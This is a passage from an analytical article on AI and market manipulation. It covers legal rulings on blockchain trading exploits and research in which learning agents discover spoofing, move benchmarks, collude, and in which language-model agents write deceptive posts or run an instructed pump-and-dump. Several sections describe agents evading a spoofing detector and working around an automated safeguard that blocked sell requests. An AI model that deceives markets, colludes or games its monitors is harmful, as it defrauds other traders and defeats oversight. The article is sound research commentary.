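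The brothers' acquittal is almost certainly final. Their jury never reached a verdict, so overturning the acquittal would mean a new trial, and the American constitution bans trying someone twice for the same offence. Prosecutors can appeal against Eisenberg's acquittal because his jury found him guilty, and the court can restore that verdict if they win.

### Is whatever the code permits allowed?

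Defenders of such trades often argue that a system's code sets its rules, so whatever the code permits is allowed. This assumes that people who use the system agree to everything its code does, and that no outside rule applies. To answer a charge of fraud, defenders must also argue that a trader who merely sends the system valid instructions hasn't deceived anyone.

The majority in *Quoine v B2C2* held the traders to what their programs had done, which seems to support the assumption about consent, but the case did not depend on code alone. Quoine's software also let it reverse the trades, and if only the code had set the rules, the reversal would have been as valid as the sale. Quoine lost because its written terms called a filled order irreversible. The result might also have been different if Boonen, who wrote B2C2's program, had set out to profit from other people's mistakes, even with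 exactly the same code.

It can also be unclear what the code permits. MEV-Boost accepted the brothers' invalid signature, but Ethereum penalized them for it by "slashing", or taking some of the ether that a validator must deposit. DL News reported that at the hearing in early 2026, Clarke asked whether this penalty operated like a rule. James's lawyer, Patrick Looby, said it was merely a disincentive. The deposit was 32 ether, then worth roughly $60,000, so even losing all of it would have been a small loss compared with the $25 million the trade made.

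There was better evidence of what the designers intended. MEV-Boost had no terms of service, but according to its specifications, it was designed to prevent validators from modifying blocks, and its developer, Flashbots, fixed the bug within 24 hours. The trade was plainly an exploit by the definition in the first section, but that didn't make it wire fraud, which requires deception.

Prosecutors argued that replacing a purchase with a sale and using an invalid signature were both deceptive. The bots' owners testified that they would not have allowed the trades if they had known what would happen. Looby replied that the bait transactions contained no promise about the order of transactions in the block, and Clarke agreed that they contained no misrepresentations. That conclusion is debatable, because the brothers used the bait to make the bots trade in anticipation of a purchase that the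 brothers didn't intend to make. A spoofer's false order works the same way, but American law forbids spoofing by name, so prosecutors don't have to charge it as ordinary fraud.

On most established exchanges, traders are bound by rules beyond those in the software. The matching engine accepts a spoofer's orders, and Nasdaq's systems accepted Athena's, but the law prohibited the conduct. By contrast, Clarke noted that the brothers' transactions "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". Eisenberg's case was mixed because he exploited Mango by moving prices on other exchanges, which Mango's code couldn't authorize.

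The two American judges therefore accepted only a narrow version of the defence, that using a flaw in a program isn't wire fraud unless someone makes a false representation. Clarke said she was not deciding whether the brothers' conduct was right, or whether it broke laws they had not been charged under.

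## Reinforcement learners that discover manipulation in simulated markets

Eisenberg and the Peraire-Bueno brothers planned their exploits in detail. Researchers have also trained agents with no plan, only a reward for making money, and some of these agents learned to manipulate the market. This is less surprising the more of the strategy the researchers supplied. An agent that picks "spoof" from a list of actions has discovered much less than one that builds a spoof from ordinary orders.

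### Manipulation as a ready-made action

Of these studies, *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) left the least for the agent to discover. Its trader moves around a small grid of squares, each representing a portfolio, and tries to reach the most valuable one. An obstacle blocks one square because nobody is selling the contract needed to reach it. The trader can go around the obstacle or move it with a "manipulative buy". From one of the squares, manipulation shortens the route from four moves to two.

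When manipulative and honest actions cost the same, manipulation was among the best choices in most squares. A fine that raised the cost of each manipulative action from 1 to 4.53 made honest trading the best choice in every square. Manipulation persisted even when it worked only half the time or one time in ten.

The researchers wrote the effect of spoofing into the model and computed the best policy directly from the model's rules, so there was nothing for an agent to discover. Their result about incentives is that a trader who knows spoofing works will do it unless the penalty is high enough.

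Mizuta's genetic algorithm, described in the first section, had more to discover, because it had to find a pattern of purchases and sales that drew in the trend-following traders. But a learning agent can start with even less help than that algorithm had.

### An agent that assembled a spoof

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) gave a learning agent only actions that an honest trader might also use. The agent traded in a simulated market with 1,010 other traders. Of these, 500 placed random orders around a private estimate of the share's value, and another 500 traded on the difference between the market price and their own estimate. The last ten, the ones a spoofer can fool, were fast traders who predicted the next price movement from order-book imbalance. The learning agent's messages reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while theirs took at least 21 microseconds.

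The agent saw the market as a handful of yes-or-no facts, such as whether it owned shares, whether it had orders waiting, and whether selling now would meet its profit target. It could choose among six actions:

1. Buy a fixed number of shares immediately.
2. Place an order to buy at slightly below the current price.
3. Replace that order with a new one that follows the market.
4. Cancel all waiting orders.
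5. Sell all its shares.
6. Do nothing.

The agent's reward was the profit or loss each time it sold its shares, minus a small charge for every message it sent to the exchange. It learned by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate, called Q, of the total future reward from each action in each situation. Byrd trained each agent for ten simulated days and tested it on ten more.

Before training any agents, Byrd wrote two fixed sets of rules using these actions, one honest and one that spoofed, to check that both could make money. Both did, but spoofing made more than ninety times as much. Byrd then trained an agent that could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing. It could not leave an order waiting, so it could not spoof, and it earned an average of $405 a day.

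The unrestricted agent could use all six actions. Its average profit depended on the size of its waiting orders, which Byrd set. It made about $24,000 a day with orders for 750 shares and about $121,000 a day with orders for 1,500, which was more than the hand-written spoofing rules made.

To earn that much, the agent has to combine its actions into a spoof. It buys shares, places and moves a large order to buy more, then sells the shares and cancels the order. Each step is innocent by itself, and Byrd rewarded the agent only for profit.

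Byrd concluded that the agent had learned to spoof because its profits came mainly from the imbalance traders and a spoofing detector gave its orders a mean score of 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1. Byrd had trained the detector, a neural network, to distinguish a hand-written spoofer from the other traders based on sequences of 20 consecutive messages. Its only inputs were whether each message placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell. On data not used in training, it missed one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences and raised 36 false alarms in about 505,000 others.

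The score of 0.755 measures how closely the agent's messages resembled the hand-written spoofer's, not how often the agent spoofed. The fixed spoofing rules scored only a little higher, at 0.842, and the honest rules scored zero.

| Trader | Its average daily profit | Average daily loss of an imbalance trader | Detector score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rules | $517 | $1,654 | 0.000 |
| Spoofing rules | $48,627 | $158,853 | 0.842 |
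| Restricted learner | $405 | $1,776 | 0.000 |
| Unrestricted learner | $61,764 | $756,587 | 0.755 |
| Learner guided by reranking | $21,871 | $83,964 | 0.043 |
| Learner guided by shaping | $19,987 | $86,130 | 0.072 |

The unrestricted learner's profit in the table comes from runs with orders for 2,500 shares, while its score is an average over all order sizes. The losses exclude the fastest imbalance trader, which did better than the other nine.

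One trader's profit is another's loss, so everyone's results should add up to about zero, and they do if each of Byrd's figures is an average per trader. On that reading, the ten imbalance traders lost about $7 million a day in total, and the agent gained less than one percent of that. Almost all the rest went to the thousand slower traders, who happened to be selling when the imbalance traders overpaid and buying when they sold too cheaply. A spoofer's profit can therefore be far smaller than the losses it causes.

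### Using the detector to guide training

Byrd then tried to train agents that could take all six actions but would not spoof. Nobody has a formula for spoofing that can be put directly into a reward, so Byrd used the detector instead, in two ways.

The first, reward shaping, multiplies the profit from each successful sale by one minus the detector's score. If the score is 0.9, a profit of $1,000 counts as $100, so training reinforces that behavior less.

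The second, action reranking, changes how the agent chooses. Normally it picks actions at random, with probabilities proportional to e^Q, so that it usually takes the one with the highest estimated reward. With reranking, the detector scores what the agent's recent messages would look like after each possible action, and the probabilities become proportional to

e^(Q × (1 − score)).

Suppose one action has a Q of 3 and another has a Q of 2. The agent normally picks the first 73 percent of the time. If the detector gives the first a score of 0.9 and the second a score of zero, that share falls to 15 percent. When Q is negative, the formula has the opposite effect, because multiplying Q by 0.1 brings it closer to zero and makes the suspicious action more likely.

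Both methods cut the detector's score by about a factor of ten or more, and the agents still made around $20,000 a day. They also avoided the unrestricted agent's rare but enormous losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when somebody traded against its large orders. Byrd concludes that the guided agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof.

The other traders' results give some reason to doubt this. An imbalance trader lost about $1,700 a day against the honest rules and about $85,000 against the guided agents. The fastest imbalance trader made about $2,000 a day against the honest agent, but lost about $15,000 against the spoofing rules and $11,000 to $12,000 against the guided agents. By this measure, the guided agents were much more like spoofers than like honest traders.

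There may be an innocent explanation. A large order from someone who really wants to buy also makes the book buy-heavy, and the guided agents could still place such orders. But the agents may also have kept misleading the imbalance traders, either in ways the detector did not recognize or too rarely to raise the average score much.

The detector could easily miss a new kind of spoofing. It learned from a single hand-written spoofer, and it ignores the size and price of orders because Byrd found that these did not improve its accuracy on that spoofer. An agent that trains against the detector is rewarded partly for getting a low score, and there may be easier ways to get one than trading honestly. Byrd cites 2020 work by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofing agent trained against a detector learned to disguise its orders as market making.

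Byrd acknowledges that guidance can inhibit only the behaviour a detector recognizes, and suggests using several detectors together, which would make evasion harder. Measuring the losses of the traders whom spoofing normally hurts would be a better test of whether it worked, since the agent cannot reduce those losses by rearranging its messages.

### Why tolerance for inventory makes spoofing pay

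Byrd's results come from one simulated market. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, examines in which markets spoofing would be a market maker's best policy. The paper is an earlier version of the study behind the Apple figures above. In those markets, a learning algorithm that finds the best policy would spoof whether or not anyone intended it to.

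Their market maker knows how many shares it holds, which is its inventory, and whether the order book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. In each period it can place a small or a large limit order on either side, buy or sell one share immediately, or do nothing. Limit orders expire at the end of the period. Its reward is

change in wealth − α × (inventory)²,

where α measures how much it dislikes holding shares. The penalty also applies if it owes shares.

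Suppose the market maker holds two Apple shares and wants to sell them, but the book is sell-heavy. Based on probabilities measured on Nasdaq, an order to sell has a 10 percent chance of trading in the next second, compared with 19 percent in a buy-heavy book. The market maker can make the book buy-heavy by placing a large order to buy, then try to sell one second later. However, the large order has a 22 percent chance of trading in a sell-heavy book, which would leave the market maker with three shares instead of two.

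A third share would raise the inventory penalty from 4α to 9α. If α is one cent, that share costs an extra 5 cents every second, far more than the spread of just over one cent that the market maker could earn, so it does better to sell by ordinary means. If α is a thousandth of a cent, the third share costs almost nothing extra, and the market maker can afford the risk.

Cartea and colleagues prove that, as α rises, the best action for a market maker with shares to sell moves through a fixed sequence: a small order to buy, a large order to buy, a large order to sell, a small order to sell, and an immediate sale. Some steps may be missing in a particular market. The market maker therefore spoofs within a band of α values, below the level at which the risk of extra inventory becomes too expensive. The width of the band depends on the spread. If the spread were zero, the market maker would gain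 nothing by waiting for someone to accept its order, so it would have no reason to spoof.

The model understates the risk of spoofing because it lets at most one share of a large order trade. Based on the average queues in the Nasdaq data, a spoofer would have to add about 120 shares to make Microsoft's book buy-heavy and about 3,700 to do the same to Intel's. In the model, either order could buy at most one share, whereas a real spoofer in Intel could end up buying thousands.

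The definition of spoofing is also broad, covering any large buy order that the market maker follows with a sell order in the next period, and the reverse. For Amazon, with five-second periods, a simulated market maker did this about 25 times in 50 periods. Much of this was not spoofing in the usual sense. In one Amazon example that the researchers examined in detail, the sequence was optimal only when the large order was meant to trade. The aim was to buy a share at the bid and sell it at the ask soon afterwards, with the tilted book speeding up the sale.

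In their later presentation, Cartea and colleagues call this "manipulation for round-trip trade" and reserve "spoofing" for cases where the trader would rather not have the large order filled. The distinction matters in law because a trader who hopes an order will be filled does not intend to cancel it first, though other traders may be misled in both cases.

### The test on Nasdaq data

The main theorem gives two conditions under which some value of α makes spoofing optimal. In a buy-heavy book, an order to sell must have a better chance of trading than an order to buy. In a sell-heavy book, the reverse must hold. The theorem also assumes that each side's chance of trading rises steadily as the book tilts towards the other side.

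Cartea and colleagues checked the two conditions for Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla in April 2023, over periods of half a second, one second and five seconds. Both conditions held in all 18 combinations of stock and period. For Apple over one second, for example, an order to buy in a buy-heavy book had a 12 percent chance of being filled, compared with 19 percent for an order to sell.

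This is good evidence that the basic incentive to spoof exists on a real exchange, but not that anybody was spoofing on Nasdaq that month. No learning algorithm traded there for the study. The researchers estimated the probabilities from historical data by adding imaginary one-share orders to the queue. They did not place any large orders to see how other traders would react.

That reaction is the weakest part of the model, which assumes that a large order always tilts the book for the following period and that traders respond to this tilt as they would to one caused by genuine orders. Cartea and colleagues relaxed the first assumption by letting the large order sometimes fail. For most of the stocks, their conditions still held with a failure rate of 20 to 50 percent, depending on the stock, but for Cisco and Intel the highest failure rates they allowed were only 4 to 20 percent. These two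 stocks also had by far the longest queues, which makes their books the hardest to tilt.

The test also does not show what value of α real market makers use. The theorem guarantees that spoofing is optimal for some values, but a particular firm's value might not be one of them.

### Losing money on trades to move a benchmark

The agents described so far profit from the shares they trade. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, studied an agent that can lose money on its trades and still make a profit overall. SEBI accuses Jane Street of doing the same. A benchmark is a published figure, such as an average of the day's trading prices, that determines what other contracts pay.

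Suppose an agent owns contracts that gain $10,000 for every cent the benchmark rises. It buys 50,000 shares for two cents more than they are each worth, losing $1,000. If these purchases raise the benchmark by one cent, the agent gains $10,000 on the contracts and is $9,000 better off overall. An agent whose reward includes the contracts therefore has a reason to learn to overpay.

In the study's simulated market, one manipulator with holdings of this kind traded alongside many other traders whose simple strategies ignored the benchmark. The manipulator used either a similarly simple strategy or one produced by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents what the agent has learned. Manipulating the benchmark reduced its gains from trading, but its gain on the benchmark more than made up for this.

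The traders as a group were worse off if we count only the gains from trading. Their total gain went up only when it included the manipulator's outside holdings. That total leaves out the losses of the people on the other side of the manipulator's contracts, who were not in the simulated market, so it could make the manipulation look harmless or even useful.

Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, had already found the same pattern of gains and losses in a market where no trader learned. The harm therefore comes from the manipulator's outside holdings, however it chooses its trades. If a firm trains an agent to trade shares and gives it no reward from the contracts, the agent has no reason to move the benchmark, even if the firm would profit.

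### A formula that rewards round trips

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (July 2026) does without other traders altogether. Its market consists of a formula for how each trade affects the price. When the agent buys a quantity v,

new price = old price + θ × v^δ + random noise,

price paid = old price + κ × v.

The term θ × v^δ is the permanent impact, which stays in the price. The term κ × v is the temporary impact, an extra cost that affects only the current trade. A sale pushes both prices down in the same way. In the experiments, θ was 0.0001, κ was 0.0003 and δ was 0.1.

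An exponent below one makes the permanent impact concave, meaning it grows more slowly than the size of the trade. With an exponent of 0.1, a trade 1,000 times as large moves the price only twice as far. Timber Hill's program, which moved its quotes by the same amount whatever the size of the purchase, behaved as if the exponent were zero.

The agent has 21 steps and must begin and end with no shares. Suppose it buys v shares at each of the first 20 steps and sells them all at the last. Let P be the starting price and d = θ × v^0.1 be the permanent price rise that each purchase causes. Random noise averages to zero, so it doesn't affect the expected profit.

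1. The first purchase takes place at P + κv, the second at P + d + κv, and so on up to the twentieth at P + 19d + κv. The numbers from 0 to 19 add up to 190, so the purchases cost 20vP + 190vd + 20κv² in total.
2. The price has now risen by 20d. The agent sells 20v at P + 20d − 20κv and receives 20vP + 400vd − 400κv².
3. The difference is 210vd − 420κv². With the values above, the expected profit is

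0.021 × v^1.1 − 0.126 × v².

The expected profit is positive as long as v is below about 0.137, and it peaks at roughly 0.0005 when v is about 0.07. Buying 1 unit at each step would lose 0.105.

The agent gains because its early purchases raise the price at which it later sells everything, and the temporary impact is the cost of doing this. As v gets smaller, the cost shrinks in proportion to v² but the gain only in proportion to v^1.1, so the gain is larger for small enough trades. If the permanent impact were linear, with an exponent of 1, both would shrink at the same rate and the expected profit would be 0.021v² − 0.126v², a loss at any size.

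Making 18 somewhat larger purchases and dividing the sale equally over the last three steps would roughly double the expected profit. Selling everything at once earns less because the temporary price impact of a large sale is costly.

### Learning the round trip from 500 attempts

It is harder to say whether an agent could find such a strategy without access to the formula, since random price changes can hide a very small profit. The researchers trained an agent with deep deterministic policy gradient, a method that uses one neural network to choose how much to trade and another to estimate the future reward. The agent received only the time, the current price and its own holdings as input. It trained on 500 episodes of 21 steps each and learned to buy for 20 steps and sell at the end.

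They compared it with a method that knew the form of the equations but not θ, κ or δ. This method estimated the three numbers from 500 or 5,000 simulated purchases spread evenly over time, then calculated the best round trip for those estimates. The researchers tested each strategy on 1,000 new simulations. The table gives average profits in ten-thousandths.

| Volatility per step | Learning agent, 500 episodes | Model-based, 500 examples | Model-based, 5,000 examples | Optimizer given the true numbers |
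|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.002) | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 23 |
| Medium (0.003) | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 25 |
| High (0.0168) | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 48 |

At low volatility, the model-based method did better than the learning agent when it had 5,000 examples but lost heavily when it had 500. At medium volatility, the learning agent beat even the 5,000-example version, which barely broke even on average. Only 5 percent of that version's 100 repetitions produced a statistically significant result, about what chance alone would give.

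At high volatility, no trader made a reliable profit. The learning agent's average of 11 could easily be luck, even though it looks better than the agent's other results. If the true average were 5, it would take about 30,000 round trips to show convincingly that the agent was making money.

The model-based method failed because it optimized using inaccurate estimates of the market. At medium volatility, for example, it estimated an exponent as 0.79 from 500 examples, when the true value was 0.1. At low volatility, its estimate of the temporary impact was a third of the true value. A method that underestimates the cost of trading will trade far too much, and optimizing more thoroughly makes it rely more on its own errors. The learning agent made no such estimates and settled on small trades. The variation in its profits is consistent with buying about 0.05 units at each step, close to the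 best value of 0.07 for that kind of round trip.

The comparison slightly favours the learning agent in one respect, because it could try round trips during training, while the model-based method had to learn from steady purchases that somebody else had chosen.

There is also a problem with the reward. As printed, it is

price × v − κ × v²,

where v is positive for a purchase. This credits the agent with the money it spends on shares. The researchers themselves show that such a reward favours buying at every step. The rules then force the agent to sell at the end, which completes the profitable round trip whether or not the agent has learned that its purchases raise the price.

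They also trained agents with the sign of the first term reversed, which is much closer to the cash a trader pays or receives. These agents learned to sell first and buy back at the end. In this market the two strategies are mirror images with the same expected profit, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the odd reward. But selling also brings in cash immediately, so an agent can come to prefer selling first without learning about price impact. The small trades are better evidence of learning, since the agent could have traded up to 15 units at a time.

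The conditions for success were also quite unrealistic. The researchers based the high volatility level on real data from Microsoft's shares in April 2018 and set the impact coefficients in realistic proportion to it. The agent earned a reliable profit only when volatility was less than a fifth of that level. Many studies have found that the immediate impact of individual trades is concave, but the formula makes a strongly concave impact permanent. If part of the price rise faded before the agent sold, the profit would shrink and might disappear. The researchers leave fading impact for future work.

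### Opponents that do not adapt

In Byrd's simulation, the imbalance traders lost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day and kept trading the same way, which no real firm would do. The probabilities in Cartea and colleagues' model come from real traders, but they stay the same however often the market maker spoofs. If false orders became common on Nasdaq, traders would presumably pay less attention to large orders, which would make spoofing less profitable.

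Fixed opponents also make an exploit easier to learn, because the same trick keeps working. If the other traders adapt, a spoof that works at first might later lose money. The agent would then need to keep learning, or learn a more general way to mislead traders.

Cartea and colleagues let two market makers trade in the same order book, and in some runs both continued to learn. Neither learned to counter the other's spoofing. In the Amazon and Cisco simulations, their large orders cancelled each other out less than 5 percent of the time, and one market maker often took advantage of an imbalance the other had created. But both market makers could gain from an imbalanced book, and the traders they misled still followed fixed probabilities.

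The simulated markets are also small. Byrd's agent distinguished at most 128 situations, and the market maker in Cartea and colleagues' model observed only its inventory and three states of the order book. A live exchange offers far more to observe, and mistakes there cost real money, so a firm would have good reason to do much of its training in a simulator. The exploits an agent can learn there depend on how the simulated traders respond. The agent may place the same orders on a real exchange, whether or not they make money there.

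## Learned collusion and trading agents built on language models

When several learning agents trade in the same market, each is part of the environment the others learn from. They may compete away one another's profits, or they may settle into a way of trading that benefits them all at other people's expense. Firms that agree to do this form a cartel, but learning agents can get a similar result without any agreement or communication.

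### Why informed traders gain by holding back

Suppose a share usually costs €100, and two traders learn that it is worth €112. The price rises by €1 for every share either of them buys, and both pay the final price.

| | Shares bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 4 and 4 | €108 | €16 each |
| Cartel | 3 and 3 | €106 | €18 each |
| One trader cheats | 4.5 and 3 | €107.50 | €20.25 and €13.50 |

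When both traders buy 4 shares, neither can earn more by changing only its own order, so this is the competitive outcome. Both earn more if they each buy only 3, but then either could earn even more by buying 4.5 while the other still buys 3. Cartel members normally resist doing this only if they expect the others to retaliate.

The cartel's extra profit comes from the sellers, who get €106 instead of €108 for a share worth €112. The price also reveals less of what the two traders know.

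### A market with learning speculators

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) puts learning agents into a richer version of this market, adapted from a standard 1985 model by Albert Kyle. A new asset trades in each period, and two speculators know its value. Noise traders buy or sell random amounts. Inattentive investors ignore the news, buying when the price is below the asset's usual value and selling when it is above. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who placed each order. It sets a price that keeps its inventory small and is close to its best estimate of the asset's value.

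To measure collusion, the researchers calculated

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. In the example above, a profit of €17.50 each would score 0.75, though it is only 9 percent more than the competitive €16.

The speculators used Q-learning, like Byrd's spoofing agent. Each had a table with an estimate for every combination of the last price, the last value, the current value and 15 possible order sizes, 46,500 entries in all. After each trade, it updated one entry:

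new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the next situation).

The agents started with random orders and gradually shifted to the orders with the highest estimates. Their input did not indicate that another speculator existed.

### Collusion through punishment

With little noise and many inattentive investors, the agents scored about 0.75 and earned roughly 10 percent more than under competition. They normally placed small orders but traded aggressively after an unusually large price move.

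To test how the agents responded when one deviated from collusion, the researchers forced one trained agent to place a larger order for a single period. It earned more than usual and the other agent earned less. In the next period both traded aggressively, which reduced both agents' profits. The researchers also disturbed the price with unexpected outside orders. The agents did not react to an order worth 0.25 percent of their usual order, but reacted about equally strongly to orders worth 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent, as if the price had crossed a threshold. When the researchers retrained the agents without access to the last price, collusion fell to zero.

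The agents learned this pattern in stages:

1. While both traded at random, large orders earned the most, so both began by trading aggressively.
2. Aggressive orders earned little against each other, and their estimates sank.
3. Small orders came to look better in situations where the last price had moved only moderately. Placing them kept price moves moderate, so the same situation recurred and the estimates for small orders rose further.
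4. After a large price move, aggressive orders still had the highest estimates, so the agents placed them.

The last step works as a threat, although the agents had no concept of a threat or a rival.

### Collusion through timidity

When the researchers made the noise a thousand times larger, the agents still earned more than under competition. But an agent forced to cheat now made extra money, and the other agent did not react.

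These profits came from a bias in how the agents learned. Suppose the other trader in the earlier example buys 4 shares, and noise traders move the price up or down by €5. An agent that also buys 4 shares either loses €4 or makes €36, while one that buys 3 either breaks even or makes €30. The larger order earns more on average (€16 against €15), but its profit depends more on luck.

If an agent has bad luck with a large order, it lowers its estimate of the order's value and stops placing such orders, so it never finds out that the estimate is too low. If it has good luck, its estimate is too high, but it keeps placing the orders and ordinary results correct the error. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates, and the effect is strongest for large orders. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning.

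An agent that trades timidly when the others don't loses a little money. If all the agents trade timidly, they all profit, as the cartel does. This takes no strategic understanding, because each agent is only making a mistake about its own orders.

Which mechanism appeared depended on how much the price revealed about the speculators' trading:

| | Little noise | Much noise |
|---|---|---|
| Many inattentive investors | Punishment | Timidity |
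| Few inattentive investors | Timidity | Timidity |

When there are few inattentive investors, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders it receives. Speculators then have to keep their orders small relative to the noise to hide what they know, so prices are uninformative even when there is little noise.

Both types of collusion weakened as the number of speculators grew. When the agents gave more weight to future profits, collusion through punishment grew stronger, but timidity hardly changed. Limiting the agents' memory could prevent punishment, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could worsen the learning bias.

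Some economists would not call timid trading collusion, because no agent punishes another for trading aggressively. A newcomer that traded aggressively against timid agents would make money and face no retaliation, so competition should undermine timid trading more easily than enforced collusion.

In the low-noise market, each speculator earned about 54 units per period, almost all of it from inattentive investors. Since profits were about 10 percent above the competitive level, only about 5 of those 54 units came from collusion. The rest came from knowing the asset's value.

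### Simple learners, long training and identical agents

The agents took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle down. At one trade per second, that would take about eight months to 1,600 years. Firms can train agents much faster in simulators, but competing firms are unlikely to train theirs together, as in this experiment. Agents that learned separately might not react to each other's trades in the same way.

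The timidity result is especially open to the objection that it depends on a simple learner. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, reproduced the bias in a similar market and found that it disappeared when agents also updated their estimates for orders they had not placed. A real trader with a reasonable model of price impact can do something similar by estimating what a larger order would have earned.

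Tran and Yu also cite a 2024 study by Deng and colleagues in which agents that set prices using deep reinforcement learning ended up closer to competition than Q-learners did, and a 2026 study by Keppo and colleagues in which language-model agents colluded less when they differed from one another.

However, Dou and colleagues found collusion across a broad range of learning rates and exploration schedules, and giving their agents a longer history of prices and orders strengthened collusion through punishment. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes follow-up work with agents that could plan ahead. After good news, they jointly pushed the price above the asset's true value and then sold to trend-following traders. More sophisticated agents may therefore be less timid but better able to coordinate manipulation.

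Goldstein also argues that results from simulations should carry over to real markets, because algorithms don't distinguish between the two. But the algorithms, like the learned spoofers, could behave the same way in a real market and still earn less there.

### Testing language models for punishment

A language model's training text may describe cartels and pump-and-dump schemes. If the model later manipulates a market, it may have learned to do so from profits in that market, reproduced behavior described in its training text, or followed its instructions. Experiments that measure only prices or profits can't distinguish between these explanations.

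Tran and Yu tested how agents respond to cheating. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to trade more aggressively or cut its price, and compared its rival's next moves with those in the original. Both markets used the same random draws as far as the software allowed.

Ten language models first traded without any training in the market. Each model's prompt included an instruction to maximize its total profit, data from the last 30 periods and the model's own notes, but didn't mention competition, collusion or punishment. In the 24 tests where traders could see each other's orders, no trader punished cheating by a statistically significant amount. Across all 140 tests, two showed a significant response, no more than would be expected by chance.

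Some models nevertheless appeared to collude. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, placed similar orders however much noise trading there was. On a scale based on order sizes, where 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel, it scored −5.1 in a market with little noise, meaning it traded far too aggressively. In a market with much noise, it scored 1.37, which looks more restrained than a cartel. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, scored close to zero in both markets.

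Training could also produce a false appearance of collusion. Tran and Yu trained an even smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, by letting it trade against copies of itself and reinforcing choices that earned more than average. Some of these traders learned to order the number shown in the prompt as the asset's value. In one market, competing traders would have ordered 1.41 times that number and a cartel 1.06 times, so these traders happened to earn about as much as a cartel would. The model traded the same way when it was alone in the market.

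### Language models that learned to keep prices high

Tran and Yu found learned punishment in a different setting, where two firms set prices for competing products. They trained Qwen3-0.6B against three types of rival and then paired each trained model with a copy of itself.

| Rival during training | What the model learned | Profit with a copy, relative to competition | Copy's response to a 10 percent price cut |
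|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | A fixed markup | About the same | None |
| A rival that copies its last price | Keep the price high | 1.50 times | None |
| A rival that often undercuts | Match price cuts | 1.49 times | Matches the cut |

The profits in the last two rows are almost identical, but only the model in the last row would punish a cheat, and its punishment was weak. A 10 percent cut was unprofitable in four of the nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5 percent were generally profitable.

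A severe price war would have stopped the rival from undercutting and earned the model more than matching the rival's cuts. The model never learned this because it rarely tried one, starting a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses. When Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a price war and trained the model on the results, it learned to wage price wars in all four runs, but in three of them it did so mostly in situations like those where the researchers had forced one.

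Of nine language models tested on pricing with no training in the test market, only GPT-5.2 reliably punished price cuts. It matched a 10 percent cut in full, but not when told that only the current period's profit counted, which suggests that its response depended on future profits. This behaviour must have come from its earlier training and the prompt. The model reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

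GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses. Open models mentioned them in up to 16 percent of theirs but never retaliated. The open models had probably learned these terms from their training text, and their stated plans predicted their behavior poorly. Tran and Yu trained models with at most 4 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence of what much larger models would learn from the same rewards.

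### A trading agent that controlled social media posts

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) examined whether a trader could learn to manipulate people's opinions. A version appeared at a conference that November as *The Accidental Pump and Dump*.

About every 30 seconds, Byrd's agent chose how many shares to buy or sell and picked a number from −1 to 1. The software converted this number into a phrase such as "extremely negative" and told a Llama 3.2 language model to write a social media post about the stock with that sentiment. Another trader read a sample of posts about once a minute and bought or sold according to their overall sentiment. Both traders used a simulated exchange that replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and a fund.

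The agent's only reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value. It was not instructed to mislead anyone and had no information about what its second number did. The language model was given the requested sentiment and some recent orders, but not the agent's holdings, so any deception came from combining the agent with the language model.

Byrd ran 180 trials with the posts and 180 without. The posts raised the agent's average daily profit about 50 percent, from $533 to $803, with gains in seven of the nine securities. The trader who read them lost 14 percent more. One post accused other traders of a pump-and-dump, citing a sale of 10,000 shares that had not happened.

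Byrd concludes that the agent learned to influence the other trader, but this is uncertain. That trader's average loss grew by only about $2.50 a day, while the agent gained an extra $270. Nearly all the additional money must have come from the replayed orders, whose owners could not react. The agent's results also varied so much that, if the trials were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in six. Both sets of trials used the same trading days, so comparing them day by day might give a clearer answer, but Byrd doesn't report that comparison. The profits also come from the periods the agent trained on.

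The experiment shows how a pump-and-dump could arise from reward alone, but it is weaker evidence that this agent learned one.

### Agents instructed to manipulate

In *Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026), the manipulation came from the instructions. Ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 traded on a virtual cryptocurrency exchange, each with a role and between $10,000 and $500,000. The researchers told a wealthy "whale" to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan its exit. They told the promoter to buy early, stir up enthusiasm and sell before the others. The small investors' instructions made them inclined to trust confident messages and follow rising prices.

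The agents chose their own words, orders and timing. Over eight runs of 72 rounds each, they wrote 6,037 messages. In one run, agents coordinated privately and promoted a token called MOON in public, and a follower took a position in it. An automated safeguard blocked several attempts to sell, but it later let a request through in a round when the creator's holdings changed. The records don't show whether that request caused the change.

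Four of the runs used this safeguard, which reviewed the agents' financial requests but not their messages. Across 5,435 recorded reviews, it flagged most of the requests it considered suspicious without blocking them, so the agents could work around the blocked requests and continue the scheme.

Li and colleagues state that they did not test whether a model would invent the tactic unprompted. Their agents show that a fairly small language model can turn a general pump-and-dump plan into specific messages and trades, so someone who wants to run such a scheme no longer has to write each step.

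### Live markets

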